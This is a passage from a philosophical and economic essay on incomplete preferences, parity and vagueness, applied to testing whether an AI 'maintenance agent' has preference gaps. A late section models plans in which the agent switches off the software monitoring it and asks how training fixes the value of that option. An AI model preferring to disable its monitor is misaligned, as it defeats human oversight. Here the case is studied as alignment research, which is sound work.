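A reflexive and transitive relation is regular if the pairs it counts as indifferent are exactly the pairs with the same standing. Eliaz and Ok's theorem holds with a regular relation, and only one regular relation fits a given set of choices. But regularity is a rule for labelling, and choices can't confirm it. Suppose the maintenance agent's menu includes an exact copy of B. The agent accepts B and the copy from all the same menus, and would do so whether it was indifferent between them or unable to compare them. Gerasimou's *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences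 in the Lab* (2021) calls the distinction "not robust" because one can redescribe every indifference as indecision without changing any predicted choice. Ribeiro and Riella's *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) clarifies that requiring the relation to be regular doesn't further restrict the choices the theory can explain.

This convention seems reasonable, since few people would say that the agent is undecided between an option and its exact copy. But it makes the verdict depend on which options the observer includes. The maintenance agent ranks no two of A, B, N and M. In a test with only those four, all have the same standing, so the method classifies the agent as indifferent among them. Adding A+ corrects the verdict on A against the others, but B, N and M still look equal until the observer also adds improved or worsened versions of them.

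Gerasimou describes a more visible sign of indecision, a reversal in which the agent accepts x and refuses y from one menu, but accepts y from another menu that also contains x. The maintenance agent does this with A and B. It accepts both when they are the only options, but when A+ is added, it still accepts B and refuses A. The agent is just as undecided between A+ and B, but none of the four menus shows a reversal between them. To produce one, the observer would have to add an option better than A+, such as (12, 4).

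### Repeated choices and randomness

Observers rarely see the whole set of options an agent finds acceptable, but they can often watch it choose from the same menu many times. Ok and Tserenjigmid apply the method to such repeated choices by letting P(x, S) be the probability that the agent picks x from menu S, and treating the options with positive probability as the acceptable ones. Choices then fit the undecided-agent model exactly when they satisfy two conditions. First, if the agent sometimes picks an option from a menu, it must also sometimes pick that option when other options are removed. Second, if the agent sometimes picks an option on a menu when it is paired with each of the options the agent sometimes picks from that menu, the agent must sometimes pick it from the full menu too.

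One of their examples has the same structure as the maintenance case. An agent picks B half the time against A and half the time against A+, but always picks A+ over A. When all three are available, it picks A+ half the time and B half the time. No complete and transitive ranking with random tie-breaking produces these choices or the ice-cream customer's.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and point out that an agent with some chance of choosing each option on every menu trivially counts as indifferent among all of them. In another of their examples, an agent picks one option over another 99% of the time. This agent more plausibly has a preference and makes occasional mistakes than is indifferent. Ignoring options chosen less often than some cut-off would address this, but it can create spurious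 gaps in the agent's preferences.

Suppose a noisy agent has a definite ranking, with A+ first, B second and A third. It picks each option with a probability proportional to a fixed weight, 16 for A+, 4 for B and 1 for A. This is the Luce model, a standard model of random choice. If the observer ignores anything chosen less than 10% of the time, the agent reproduces every row of the maintenance agent's table:

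| Menu | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A+ | Accepted, with a 10% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 20% | 80% | – | A, B |
| {A, A+} | 6% | – | 94% | A+ |
| {A+, B} | – | 20% | 80% | A+, B |
| {A, A+, B} | 5% | 19% | 76% | A+, B |

Choice frequencies can be used to identify this agent. In the Luce model, an improvement multiplies an option's odds by the same factor against every rival. If improving A to A+ raises its odds against B from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, then the odds of choosing A+ over A are 16:1. An agent that picks at random when it has a preferential gap between two options can choose A+ over A every time and still split evenly between A+ and B.

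An agent whose ranking is complete at any moment but keeps changing is harder to detect. Suppose it draws a new weight w at random between 1/3 and 2/3 before each decision. It always picks A+ over A, picks A over B half the time, and picks A+ over B about 62% of the time, which looks much like a gap. But it picks the inferior compromise, N−, about 45% of the time against A alone or B alone, and never when both are available, which breaks the second condition. Offering N− can therefore separate an undecided agent from an unstable one, even if N− is of no interest in itself.

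Exploration can also produce random choices, and Ok and Tserenjigmid treat it separately. An agent that usually takes the best option but occasionally tries the second best breaks the same condition. It will sometimes pick the worst of three options when only that option and one other are available, because the worst is then second best, but it will never pick it when all three are available.

### What people do

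Random choice is one sign of indecision, and putting off the decision is another. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) retells a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop, found two attractive encyclopedias, could not decide between them and bought neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one.

Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer tested for indecision by letting subjects postpone a choice. Subjects could commit to a sure gain, commit to a lottery with two equally likely gains, or wait until a second session to decide. Committing early came with a small bonus, so an indifferent subject would commit early. Subjects' choices violated completeness to a significant extent.

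Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked people to choose a headset from every menu that could be made from five models. Some had to choose, and others could defer for a small fee. About a third of the second group deferred at least once. Of the people who had to choose, 57% made choices free of cycles, compared with 71% of those who could defer. Some of that difference is automatic, because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. The gap was much smaller after the researchers subtracted the consistency that random choosers would achieve on the same menus, with scores of 0.57 for those who had to choose and 0.61 for those who could defer.

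Unlike those two experiments, Gerasimou's recorded sets of acceptable options. He recruited 282 people, half for a forced-choice treatment and half for a free-choice one, and showed each person 50 menus of two, three or four options drawn from six pairs of £10 gift cards. People in both treatments could select as many options as they liked, and those in the free-choice treatment could also select "I'm not choosing now", at a small cost.

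The payment rules gave people a reason to select carefully. At the end, the computer drew one menu for each person. People who had selected only some of its options picked one to keep, and lost part of their cash if they had not selected that option earlier. People who had selected every option received one at random, so selecting everything was risky for anyone who liked one option less than the others.

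Gerasimou compared each person's choices with three models. The first was utility maximization, with ties allowed. The second was Eliaz and Ok's model, in which people accept every option that nothing else beats. In the third, dominant choice, people choose only if some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defer. A model counted as explaining someone if it needed changes to no more than 10 of their 50 decisions. None of the simulated random choosers came closer than 18. After excluding nine people who always deferred or always selected everything, he found:

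| Best-fitting model | Forced choice (138 people) | Free choice (135 people) | Both (273 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximization | 46% | 24% | 36% |
| Undominated choice (Eliaz and Ok) | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| Dominant choice | 0% | 28% | 14% |
| None of the three | 45% | 42% | 44% |

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026), a later analysis of the experiment, gives similar totals. Utility maximization best explains 33%, and the two models with incomplete preferences best explain 22%.

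The share of utility maximizers is about half as large when people can defer as when they must choose, and a larger share of dominant choosers makes up most of the difference. Some of the people who looked like utility maximizers when they had to choose would probably have deferred if they could. Laziness doesn't explain the deferrals very well, because people took longer to defer on larger menus and often had to scroll down to find the button. Having too many options doesn't explain them well either, since people deferred most often when there were only two.

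The evidence for Eliaz and Ok's own test is thin. Their model fitted 19 people best, and only six of those revealed preferences that separate indifference from indecision as the theory describes. Dominant choice did better, with 30 of 38 people showing both indifference and indecision. It also distinguishes the two more sharply. A deferring version of the maintenance agent would accept both B and its exact copy, but would accept neither A nor B from {A, B}, so an observer can tell indifference from indecision without relying on regularity.

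These shares depend on how many mistakes the analysis allows and which models it tests. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) examined only the forced-choice group, considered only complete preferences, and allowed up to 15 changes. It found that utility maximization explained the choices of 72% of people well. All three models, like the sweetening test, also rely on transitivity. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, found incompleteness and intransitivity together in its data. No one has yet built this combination into the standard models of risk and uncertainty.

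### What a test on an AI system would need

An experimenter can ask an AI system to choose far more often than a person would tolerate, and can decide which menus it sees. Control over the menus matters a good deal because, as Cajueiro and Ribeiro show in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, testing for an incomplete preference is computationally hard when observers can't choose the menus, and may even take an infinite amount of data. Six options give only 57 menus of two or more, so an experimenter can present every menu a hundred times with 5,700 choices. That is easy if each choice is a line of text, but expensive if each is a day's work on a company's computers.

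Choices between pairs are enough to construct the agent's preferences if the theory is true. The larger menus test whether it is true, and some should include an option like N−, which is not worse than any single alternative but is not the best on any weighting. Each option also needs a slightly better and a slightly worse version. The improvement must be large enough for the system to notice, which the experimenter can check by offering A+ against A. If the order is shuffled, the same comparison can also identify a system that simply takes the first option listed, because it will split evenly on every pair, including A+ and A.

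To learn which options the system accepts, the experimenter should ask it to list every option it would be willing to carry out, and also sample its choices repeatedly. Sampling misses preference gaps that the system always settles the same way, as when the cautious agent takes B every time. A list can reveal those gaps, but it is only a self-report unless it affects what happens. The experimenter can adapt Gerasimou's payment rule and carry out one of the listed options at random, so that a system that lists an inferior option may have to carry it out.

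Finally, the system should be able to defer. The maintenance agent, for example, could leave the job and ask an operator to decide. Deferral should carry a small penalty, as it did for Gerasimou's subjects, so that an indifferent system has a reason to choose an option itself. The test also needs a control, because developers may have trained the system to ask for guidance whatever the options are. In their first experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues included menus with a single headset, where there was nothing to decide, and excluded 58 people who deferred on them anyway. If an AI system defers when it has only one option, or when its options are A+ and A, its deferral between A and B is poor evidence of a gap.

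## Parity and vagueness: two other accounts of unranked options

If the maintenance agent passes all of these tests, then on the economists' theories it has no preference between A and B. Philosophers have found the ice-cream pattern in judgements about value too, and have explained it in two other ways. Ruth Chang thinks such options can stand in a fourth relation, parity, alongside better, worse and equally good. John Broome thinks it is vague which option is better.

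Chang and Broome write about how good options are, while the economists write about what an agent prefers. An argument that works for value may fail for preference, so it is best to consider Chang's and Broome's arguments as claims about value before applying them to a machine.

### The small-improvement argument

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues against the Trichotomy Thesis, the assumption that if two things are comparable in value, then one is better or they are equally good. She takes every comparison to be in some respect, such as creativity or goodness as a career, though the respect may be just a list of everything relevant. To avoid settling the matter by definition, she counts two things as comparable if any positive relation holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things are related and not just how they aren't, as "neither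 better nor worse" does.

She argues by elimination that there is a fourth relation, because some pairs are comparable even though they stand in none of the three usual relations, and vagueness does not explain these cases.

For the first step, Chang uses the small-improvement argument. One of her examples compares a career in law with a career in philosophy:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
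2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the philosophical one.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good either.

This is the sweetening test with "better" in place of "preferred". The first and third premises are open to doubt, because one career may be better even if nobody can tell. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is an implausible explanation. Someone tastes coffee and jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to them. They also judge that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not the coffee. They have tasted both drinks, and nobody is better placed to know which one they like more.

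Chang's other case is an appointments committee that has studied two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The members don't feel uncertain, and think they have positive evidence that neither candidate is ahead. Chang says that anyone who thinks people are mistaken in all such cases needs to explain the mistake. This case is less convincing than the coffee case, because a careful committee can feel sure of something false.

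A more abstract version doesn't rely on judgements about particular cases. Suppose we improve one of two very different things a dollar at a time, from clearly worse than the other to clearly better, and suppose that a single dollar can never turn a worse thing into a better one. Then some version in the series must be neither better nor worse than the other thing. It can't be exactly equal either, because then fifty cents less would make it worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn a worse thing into a better one.

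The argument depends on the assumption about the dollar, which is plausible for careers but need not hold for a machine. Options of the form (t, 4) are versions of A with different levels of task success. The maintenance agent prefers B to them when t is 7 or less, prefers them to B when t is 16 or more, and leaves them unranked against B in between, so a single point never reverses its preference. But an agent that always uses w = 1/2 is indifferent at t = 10, prefers B at t = 9.5, and prefers the version of A at t = 10.5, so a single point can reverse its preference.

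### What small changes prove

The step to the fourth line of the argument relies on transitivity, as the sweetening test does. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly how much transitivity the step needs. They show that a small improvement is one of three changes that could support the same conclusion.

| Change to x | Observed pattern, where neither x nor y is better | Condition needed to conclude that x and y are unranked |
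|---|---|---|
| Small improvement | The new version is better than x but not better than y | Anything better than one of two equals is better than the other |
| Small worsening | x is better than the new version, but y is not | Anything worse than one of two equals is worse than the other |
| Neutral change | The new version is equal to x, but better or worse than y | Two things equal to a third are equal to each other |

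To illustrate the neutral change, van Hees and colleagues describe a music lover who enjoys two Bob Dylan concerts equally and has no preference between the first concert and a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*. But she prefers the second concert to the opera, because Dylan sang a particular song that night. If her indifference is transitive, she can't be indifferent between the first concert and the opera.

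Suzumura consistency is a weaker condition. It requires that if a chain of weak preferences leads from x to y, then y is not strictly preferred to x. If the maintenance agent satisfied only this condition, its choices would still show that B is unranked against A or against A+, but not which.

Without any such condition, the pattern could come from a complete ranking with intransitive indifference, as under Lehrer and Teper's rule. Such a ranking need not contain any cycle of strict preferences, so every menu can still have an option at least as good as all the others. Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that if we assume completeness, the same three judgements imply just as quickly that transitivity fails. The judgements alone therefore don't favour incompleteness over intransitivity, or the reverse.

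Chang has a good answer in the case of value. In later work that Raleigh discusses, Chang relies on the principle that if two things are equally good in some respect, either can replace the other in any comparison in that respect. That seems close to what "equally good" means. It is much less obvious that an agent's indifference must work this way. Raleigh cites an experiment by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that a significant majority of people would violate transitivity in hard cases. An AI system trained on human writing might do the same.

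### The chaining argument

So far, Chang has argued only that some things are not better, worse or equal. Most philosophers would conclude that those things are incomparable. To show that some of them are comparable, she gives a second argument, about artists:

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, because Mozart is clearly more creative.
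3. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, in which each differs from the next by a small change in one respect of creativity.
4. If two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
5. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.
6. Since none of the usual three relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, they stand in a fourth.

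The argument depends mostly on its fourth line, which Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. She doesn't think it holds in every case. If a lawyer's salary rises step by step from $82,000 to $515,600, a raise might eventually add something new to the comparison, such as membership of the upper class, and so change more than one respect.

The principle also fails where a rule compares options without weighing one consideration against another. Suppose one state of affairs is better than another if and only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If the numbers stand for two people's well-being, (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, but raising the 9 in the second pair to 10 makes the second state better than the first.

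The maintenance agent breaks the principle too. It prefers B to (7, 4), but raising the first score by a hundredth of a point, to (7.01, 4), creates a gap between that option and B. Chang could treat this as another exception, since the agent follows a rule that requires every weighting to agree. But unlike the rule about well-being, this one balances the two scores, within limits. If it is an exception, then so is any agent whose gaps begin at an exact point, and the chaining argument can't show that such an agent's unranked options are comparable.

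### Three objections to the chain

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, argues that small changes in one respect can alter what sort of comparison is needed. Suppose career B scores 5 for salary and 10 for working environment. Career A, which scores 1 for salary and 5 for environment, is worse in both respects, so nobody has to weigh salary against environment. If A's salary score rises step by step to 10, the comparison requires weighing the two once it passes B's. The two sides disagree about whether this weighing is possible.

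Chang could start the series from a career that is slightly better paid than B but much worse to work in. Boot replies that if the difference in pay is trivial, we can ignore it and judge B better without weighing. If the difference is not trivial, saying that B is better assumes that the two considerations can be weighed. And even if B is better than the first career in the series, the small steps lead from a choice that reason settles to one that it doesn't, which several philosophers regard as a sign of incomparability.

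The maintenance agent example suggests that the first of these points is weaker than it looks. As t rises from zero, (t, 4) overtakes B on task success at t = 4, but the agent still prefers B until t = 7. An agent can therefore start to need trade-offs without immediately losing its ability to compare the options. Boot's last point fits the agent better, because at t = 7 it no longer has a preference between the two.

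In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) thinks the chain is probably a sorites argument, which uses a vague word to get from premises that seem true to an absurd conclusion. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so by repetition a person with a million pounds is not rich. The second premise seems true only because "rich" has no sharp boundary. Similarly, "comparable with Mozart" may have a blurred boundary somewhere between Talentlessi and Michelangelo. We would then find it hard to believe that one small change could cross it, even if Michelangelo were definitely not comparable with Mozart.

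If the boundary is sharp, the chain is not a sorites, but then Chang's principle directly contradicts the opposing view. The chain therefore adds nothing, and the argument depends entirely on defending the principle.

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), Chang replies that to be comparable is just to stand in one of certain relations, so "comparable" can't be vague unless one of those relations is. But Elson's opponent can accept this. It may well be vague which sculptors in the series count as worse than Mozart, and that wouldn't make Michelangelo a borderline case, just as the vagueness of "rich" doesn't make a billionaire one.

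Chang also answers Henrik Andersson, who objects that her principle assumes what she needs to prove. Andersson suggests that any difference consists of many small differences in single respects, so if no small difference can produce incomparability, no difference can. Chang replies that she applies the principle only to a limited set of cases, and that differences between incomparable things presumably break down into small steps too. In the end, she asks readers to consider Mozart and Michelangelo for themselves. Her argument therefore rests on an intuition that Elson can explain without assuming it is true, which makes chaining the weakest part of her case.

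### Broome's view that it is vague which is better

Broome agrees that many options seem unranked, but he attributes this to vagueness rather than to a fourth relation or a definite lack of ranking. Some colours are definitely redder than a certain reddish orange, others definitely are not, and for the colours in between it is unclear. Broome thinks "better than" works the same way, and that all seemingly unranked options are in the unclear region. His latest statement of this view is a chapter in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz.

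He relies on supervaluation, a standard theory of vagueness. A vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them, definitely false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. Even if it is indeterminate whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, it can be definitely true that either one is more creative or they are equally creative, because this holds on every sharpening.

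One of his arguments uses what he calls the collapsing principle. Applied to value, it states that if x is definitely not better than y, but it is not definite that y is not better than x, then y is definitely better than x. The idea is that y has a higher standing than x, which is enough to make it better.

The collapsing principle rules out a definite lack of ranking. Suppose that for some range of salaries, a legal career is definitely not better than, worse than or equal to a philosophical one. Since "better" is vague, at some slightly higher salaries it will be unclear whether the legal career is better, though the philosophical career will definitely not be better. The principle then implies that the legal career is definitely better at those salaries, which contradicts its being unclear. So if "better" is vague in this way, there can be no range of salaries at which the two careers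 are definitely unranked.

Broome now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who prefers to take holidays in large countries but doesn't care about size beyond that. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination for Elson than France, but France might be better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which requires France to be definitely large. Applied to France and China, the principle implies that France is definitely not large. Broome regards the example as contrived and thinks the principle may still hold in ordinary cases, but no longer treats it as conclusive.

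He also argues from gradation. As a legal career improves, it seems to come steadily closer to being better than the philosophical one. Vagueness would explain this, because each improvement makes the legal career better on more sharpenings. If the two careers were definitely unranked, every version of the legal career in that range would have exactly the same status. In the maintenance example, A beats B on half of the range of acceptable weightings and A+ beats B on about 62% of it, so A+ is closer to being better than B. But someone who thinks the agent has a definite gap can accept these figures and treat them as measuring how near the gap is to closing.

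Chang objects that Broome's arguments require all the versions of a career to form a single series, in which each comes closer than the last to being definitely better. But sometimes a small change introduces a new consideration, or makes a career worse by upsetting a balance. Chang also relies on such a series, but she needs only one that works.

### How people resolve hard cases

Chang's main argument against the vagueness account is about what it takes to settle a case. In one example, Jack must sort people into "bald" and "not bald", with nothing at stake. Herbert is a borderline case even though Jack knows everything about his hair, and Jack could reasonably flip a coin to decide where to put him. If Jill puts Herbert in the other group, she and Jack don't really disagree, and once someone stipulates where the line is, there is nothing left to find out.

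Suppose Jack must decide whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo. A coin toss would not settle the question. If Jill gives the opposite answer, they have a real disagreement and can offer arguments for their views. Chang calls what an arbitrary ruling leaves unresolved a "resolutional remainder", and argues that vague cases don't leave one.

Defenders of vagueness have suggested that the remainder is just unease, which may arise because careers matter so much or because other sensible people would have ruled differently. In the 2022 paper, Chang answers with the example of a teacher who has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the answer and the teacher may feel no unease, but declaring one painting more beautiful still doesn't settle which one is.

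A more serious objection is that there are several acceptable ways to weigh the aspects of creativity, which look just like the sharpenings of a vague word. Chang replies that people also really disagree about the weights. Whether originality matters more than clarity to philosophical talent is a question about philosophy, and nobody would answer it by stipulation.

This is a strong argument against treating "more creative" like "bald", but less clearly an argument for parity. Someone who thinks there is a right answer that nobody knows would also expect a question to remain after a coin toss, as would someone who thinks the artists are incomparable. Chang has separate arguments against both views, but the one against incomparability is the chain argument.

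Chang and Broome also disagree about sequences of choices. Suppose someone gives up A+ for B, and later gives up B for A. If the weightings are sharpenings, giving up A+ for B is right only if w is at most 6/13 (about 0.46), and giving up B for A is right only if w is at least 0.5. No weighting makes both choices right, so Broome concludes that the person definitely made a mistake, although it may be indeterminate which choice was the mistake. Chang thinks both choices can be rational, because hard cases leave people free to change direction in life, even at some loss.

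### One set of weights, two readings

The weights in the running example fit both a definite gap and vagueness, so the example can't be used to choose between them. On the multi-utility theory, the maintenance agent's acceptable weights together define one incomplete preference relation, and the agent definitely has no preference between A and B. But each weight also defines a complete ranking on its own. As Elson describes the vagueness view, it is indeterminate which comparison holds because it is indeterminate how to weigh the relevant features. If we apply this view to the agent, it has a complete ranking, but there is no fact about which one.

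The two readings agree on any comparison that comes out the same under all the weights. They differ on many other statements, including some about the slightly worse compromise N− = (6.9, 6.9).

| Statement about the agent | Definite gap | Vague ranking |
|---|---|---|
| It prefers A+ to A | True | True |
| It prefers A to B | False | Indeterminate |
| It prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent | False | True |
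| It prefers A+ to B, or it prefers B to A | False | True |
| It prefers at least one of A and B to N− | False | True |

The last row matters for behaviour. N− is not the best of the three options on any weight, so on the vague reading it is definitely not the agent's top choice from a menu of all three, although no single option is definitely preferred to it. An agent that chooses in line with a vague ranking will therefore refuse N− there. An agent with a definite gap would accept N− under Eliaz and Ok's rule, but refuse it under the stricter rule of choosing only what is best on some weight. So accepting N− is evidence against a vague ranking, while refusing it is consistent with either a vague ranking or a definite gap.

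If a machine's workings can be inspected, its design may help show whether the agent definitely lacks a preference or has a vague one. If the program checks whether all the weights agree and takes a separate path when they don't, it seems natural to say that the agent definitely has no preference. But if the system uses one weight at a time, and that weight drifts within a range as the wording of its instructions changes, then the system has a definite ranking at each moment, and it is unclear which of these rankings counts as the agent's own. Vagueness describes that system better. Large neural networks seldom come with an explicit list of such weights, and for them the choice between the two readings may have no clear answer.

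### Formal models of parity

If parity is more than a name for unranked options, a model should give a positive description of it. Joshua Gert proposed giving each item a range of values instead of a single number. One item is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, rejects the model because it violates basic axioms of comparability. In the maintenance example, the ranges of A and A+ overlap, so Gert's rule fails to count A+ as better than A, although A+ is just A with better work. The rule ignores that the values of A and A+ rise and fall together as the weight changes.

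A model by Wlodek Rabinowicz keeps track of that. It starts from the idea that one thing is better than another if preferring it is the fitting attitude, the one that people ought to have. Let K be the set of all preference orderings that it would be permissible for someone to have. Then:

- x is better than y if every ordering in K ranks x above y.
- x and y are equally good if every ordering in K ranks them level.
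- x and y are on a par if some ordering in K ranks x above y and another ranks y above x.
- x and y are incomparable if every ordering in K leaves them unranked.

The last case arises only if some of the orderings in K are incomplete. If K contains only the rankings that the maintenance agent's acceptable weights produce, then A+ is better than A, A and B are on a par, and the compromise N is exactly as good as a coin toss between A and B.

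The economists treat the set of weights as parts of one agent's incomplete preferences. Broome treats the same weights as ways of making a vague comparison precise, and Rabinowicz treats them as different preferences that a reasonable agent could have.

A gap is the absence of a weak preference between two options in either direction. Parity adds that it would be permissible to prefer either one. But a gap can also exist where preferring either option would be a mistake, as it would be if the options were incomparable in Rabinowicz's sense.

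Chang's distinction between considerations that can and can't be balanced suggests another difference between agents. If A's task success rises to 16, the maintenance agent prefers A to B, because its weights limit how much one score can count against the other. An agent that accepted every weight from 0 to 1 would never prefer (t, 4) to B, however high t is, because at w = 0 only permissions count. Small improvements leave both agents without a preference, so an experimenter would need a large one to show that only the maintenance agent trades one score against the other. But the multi-utility theory can describe both agents, so this difference alone does not require a fourth relation.

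Parity doesn't obviously give an agent better guidance, either. Boot points out that if two options are on a par, the agent may permissibly choose either, even though the choice may matter a great deal. The same is true if the options are incomparable in Joseph Raz's sense. Chang's fullest answer is that someone facing parity can commit to one option and thereby create a reason for it, but this describes what an agent can do after comparing the options has failed to settle the choice.

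Rabinowicz's model also defines value in terms of attitudes, which Chang resists. She holds that how two things compare is a separate question from how someone should respond to them, and that connecting the two requires substantive argument. She thinks such a model may correctly identify which things are on a par without explaining what parity is.

### From value to an AI's motivation

Chang thinks her conclusion applies to attitudes too. She argues that if parity is possible, a rational agent can have an attitude towards two options other than preferring one, preferring the other or being indifferent. She also allows that the considerations behind a comparison may reduce to someone's preferences. But two options can be on a par in value without a system having a gap between them, and a system can have a gap between options that are not on a par.

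Suppose that A and B are on a par as ways of looking after the company's computers. One maintenance agent might always use w = 0.4 and choose B, and another might always use w = 0.6 and choose A. Neither agent has any gaps, and if both weights are permissible, neither is making a mistake. Now suppose that using access nobody granted is plainly worse than leaving work undone. The original agent would still have a gap between A and B because of the range of weights its engineers chose, so the gap would not be evidence of parity.

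To move from parity in value to parity in a system's motivation, we have to assume that the system assesses options by some standard, that the standard applies to both options, and that the system's choices follow the assessment. Chang distinguishes incomparable things from things to which a comparison doesn't apply, such as the number five when we are comparing how beautiful things sound. A system might lack a preference because its standard doesn't apply to one of the options, and that would not be parity.

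Besides lacking a preference between A and B, the system must treat a preference for either as permissible. Its own choices between them might not reveal this, but its assessment of another agent's choices could. If it regards A and B as on a par, it should count neither choice as an error, but it should count choosing A over A+ as one. If it regards them as incomparable, it might refuse to assess any preference between them, or reject all such preferences. These assessments would be self-reports, with the usual weaknesses, but they would be about parity and not just the absence of a preference.

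Finally, the system's indifference has to work like equality in value, so that if it is indifferent between two options, either can replace the other in its other comparisons. Otherwise, the small-improvement pattern may just be intransitive indifference.

Even with these assumptions, Chang's best argument against vagueness does not carry over easily. If engineers toss a coin and set the maintenance agent's weight to 0.6, they have not settled whether A is better than B. But the agent now prefers A, and no further question remains about whether it really prefers B. Although an arbitrary ruling leaves open which option is better, it need not leave open what the agent prefers, because the ruling itself changes the agent's motivation.

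An observer can declare that the agent prefers A, but this doesn't change the agent's weights. If the agent's ranking has a definite gap, the declaration is false. If the ranking is vague, the declaration is one acceptable description of it, but someone who used it to predict the agent's next choice could easily be wrong.

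## Options the system has never represented

Parity and vagueness both require that an agent represent two options and have some standard for comparing them. A trained AI system may lack both the representation and the standard when it meets an option unlike anything in its training. Whether the system then has a gap in its preferences depends on how the option is new.

### Three kinds of novelty

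Suppose the engineers train the maintenance agent on examples instead of setting its weights by hand, and it ends up with the same range of acceptable weights. (Whether training could produce such a range is a separate question.) In the examples, both scores run from 0 to 20, but no option scores above 12 on both.

Some new options combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way. For example, option (14, 14) has two scores that are each familiar but have never occurred together. It is worth 14 on every acceptable weighting, so an agent that applies its usual rule will prefer it to A, B and all the other options considered so far.

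Other options take a familiar feature to an unfamiliar extreme, as (1000, 4) does with task success. The training examples don't favour either of two ways to extend the value of task success to such a high score. If the value keeps rising in a straight line, the option is worth between 336 and 668, and the agent prefers it to (12, 12). If the value levels off at a score of 20, the option is worth between 9.33 and 14.67, and the agent has a gap between it and (12, 12).

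An option can also have a feature that never varied in training. Let s be 1 if a plan switches off the software that monitors the agent, and 0 if it doesn't. No plan in training could do this, so s was always 0. The value of an option is now w·t + (1−w)·r + k·s, where k is the value of switching off the monitor. Every training example multiplies k by zero, so any k fits the training choices. Option (7, 7, 1) is worth 7 + k, and what the agent prefers depends on k:

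| k | (7, 7, 1) against N = (7, 7, 0) | (7, 7, 1) against A or B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | prefers (7, 7, 1) | prefers (7, 7, 1) |
| between 0 and 1 | prefers (7, 7, 1) | gap |
| 0 | indifferent | gap |
| between −1 and 0 | prefers N | gap |
| −1 or less | prefers N | prefers A or B |

The gaps in the last column come from the range of weights, and would remain even if everyone knew k. The comparison with N matters most because the weights don't affect it.

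The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson draw a similar distinction between ways of becoming aware of new possibilities. Their *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives the example of a person who wonders whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy. Realising that it could be a drama is expansion, the discovery of a further value of a familiar property. Realising that the difficulty of the film's language also matters is refinement, the discovery of a new property. New combinations require neither, because their model already includes every combination that the agent considers consistent. But Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* uses a broader definition, on which an agent is aware of a possibility only if the agent could factor it into the decision without further evidence or reflection. A new combination can fail that test if the agent has to work out what it would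 involve.

### The argument for a gap

The argument that the agent has a gap between (7, 7, 1) and N goes like this:

1. The training choices fit every value of k.
2. Nothing else about the system determines k.
3. If nothing determines k, there is no fact about which of the two options the agent weakly prefers.
4. So it weakly prefers neither to the other, which is a preferential gap.

The first premise is true but understates the problem. Training doesn't establish that s adds a fixed amount to an option's value. The training examples are compatible with task success counting against an option when s is 1, so they don't even settle whether the agent prefers (8, 7, 1) to (7, 7, 1). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the general point with a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. These purchases fit a shopper who likes apples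 more, but they also fit one with a peculiar utility function that assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases.

But the same is true of nearly every option outside the training examples. For example, one rule values options in the usual way, except that it subtracts 3(t − 12)(r − 12) when both scores exceed 12. It also fits all the training choices, but it values (14, 14) at 2 instead of 14. If a rival rule were enough to create a gap, the agent would have gaps almost everywhere. The argument therefore depends on the second premise.

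In a simple linear model, the second premise is false. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts each coefficient after each example in proportion to the error and to the feature that the coefficient multiplies. Since s is always 0, k is never adjusted and keeps its starting value, which is typically a small random number. If the method also shrinks every coefficient a little at each step, k drifts towards zero. Two agents trained on the same examples could end up with k = 0.3 and k = −0.3. One would prefer (7, 7, 1) to N and the other would prefer N. Each agent would therefore have a definite preference, even though their training didn't determine which one.

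This reasoning applies only loosely to a large neural network, which has no single coefficient for switching off a monitor. If anything, the second premise looks less plausible there. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about oversight and sabotage, so how it treats the option depends on much more than its random starting values.

The last step also has a problem. Someone with Broome's view could accept the first three lines but conclude instead that the agent has a vague ranking, since for each value of k the agent prefers one option or is indifferent.

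The argument also implies far too large a gap. The training choices put no limits on k, so if every k were acceptable, no improvement in the other scores could make the agent prefer a plan with s = 1. It would have a gap between (1000, 1000, 1) and (0, 0, 0). An agent might be like that, but it would be surprising, and an experimenter could easily check. Something presumably limits k, and it might also determine k's exact value.

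### Whether a fixed network settles the matter

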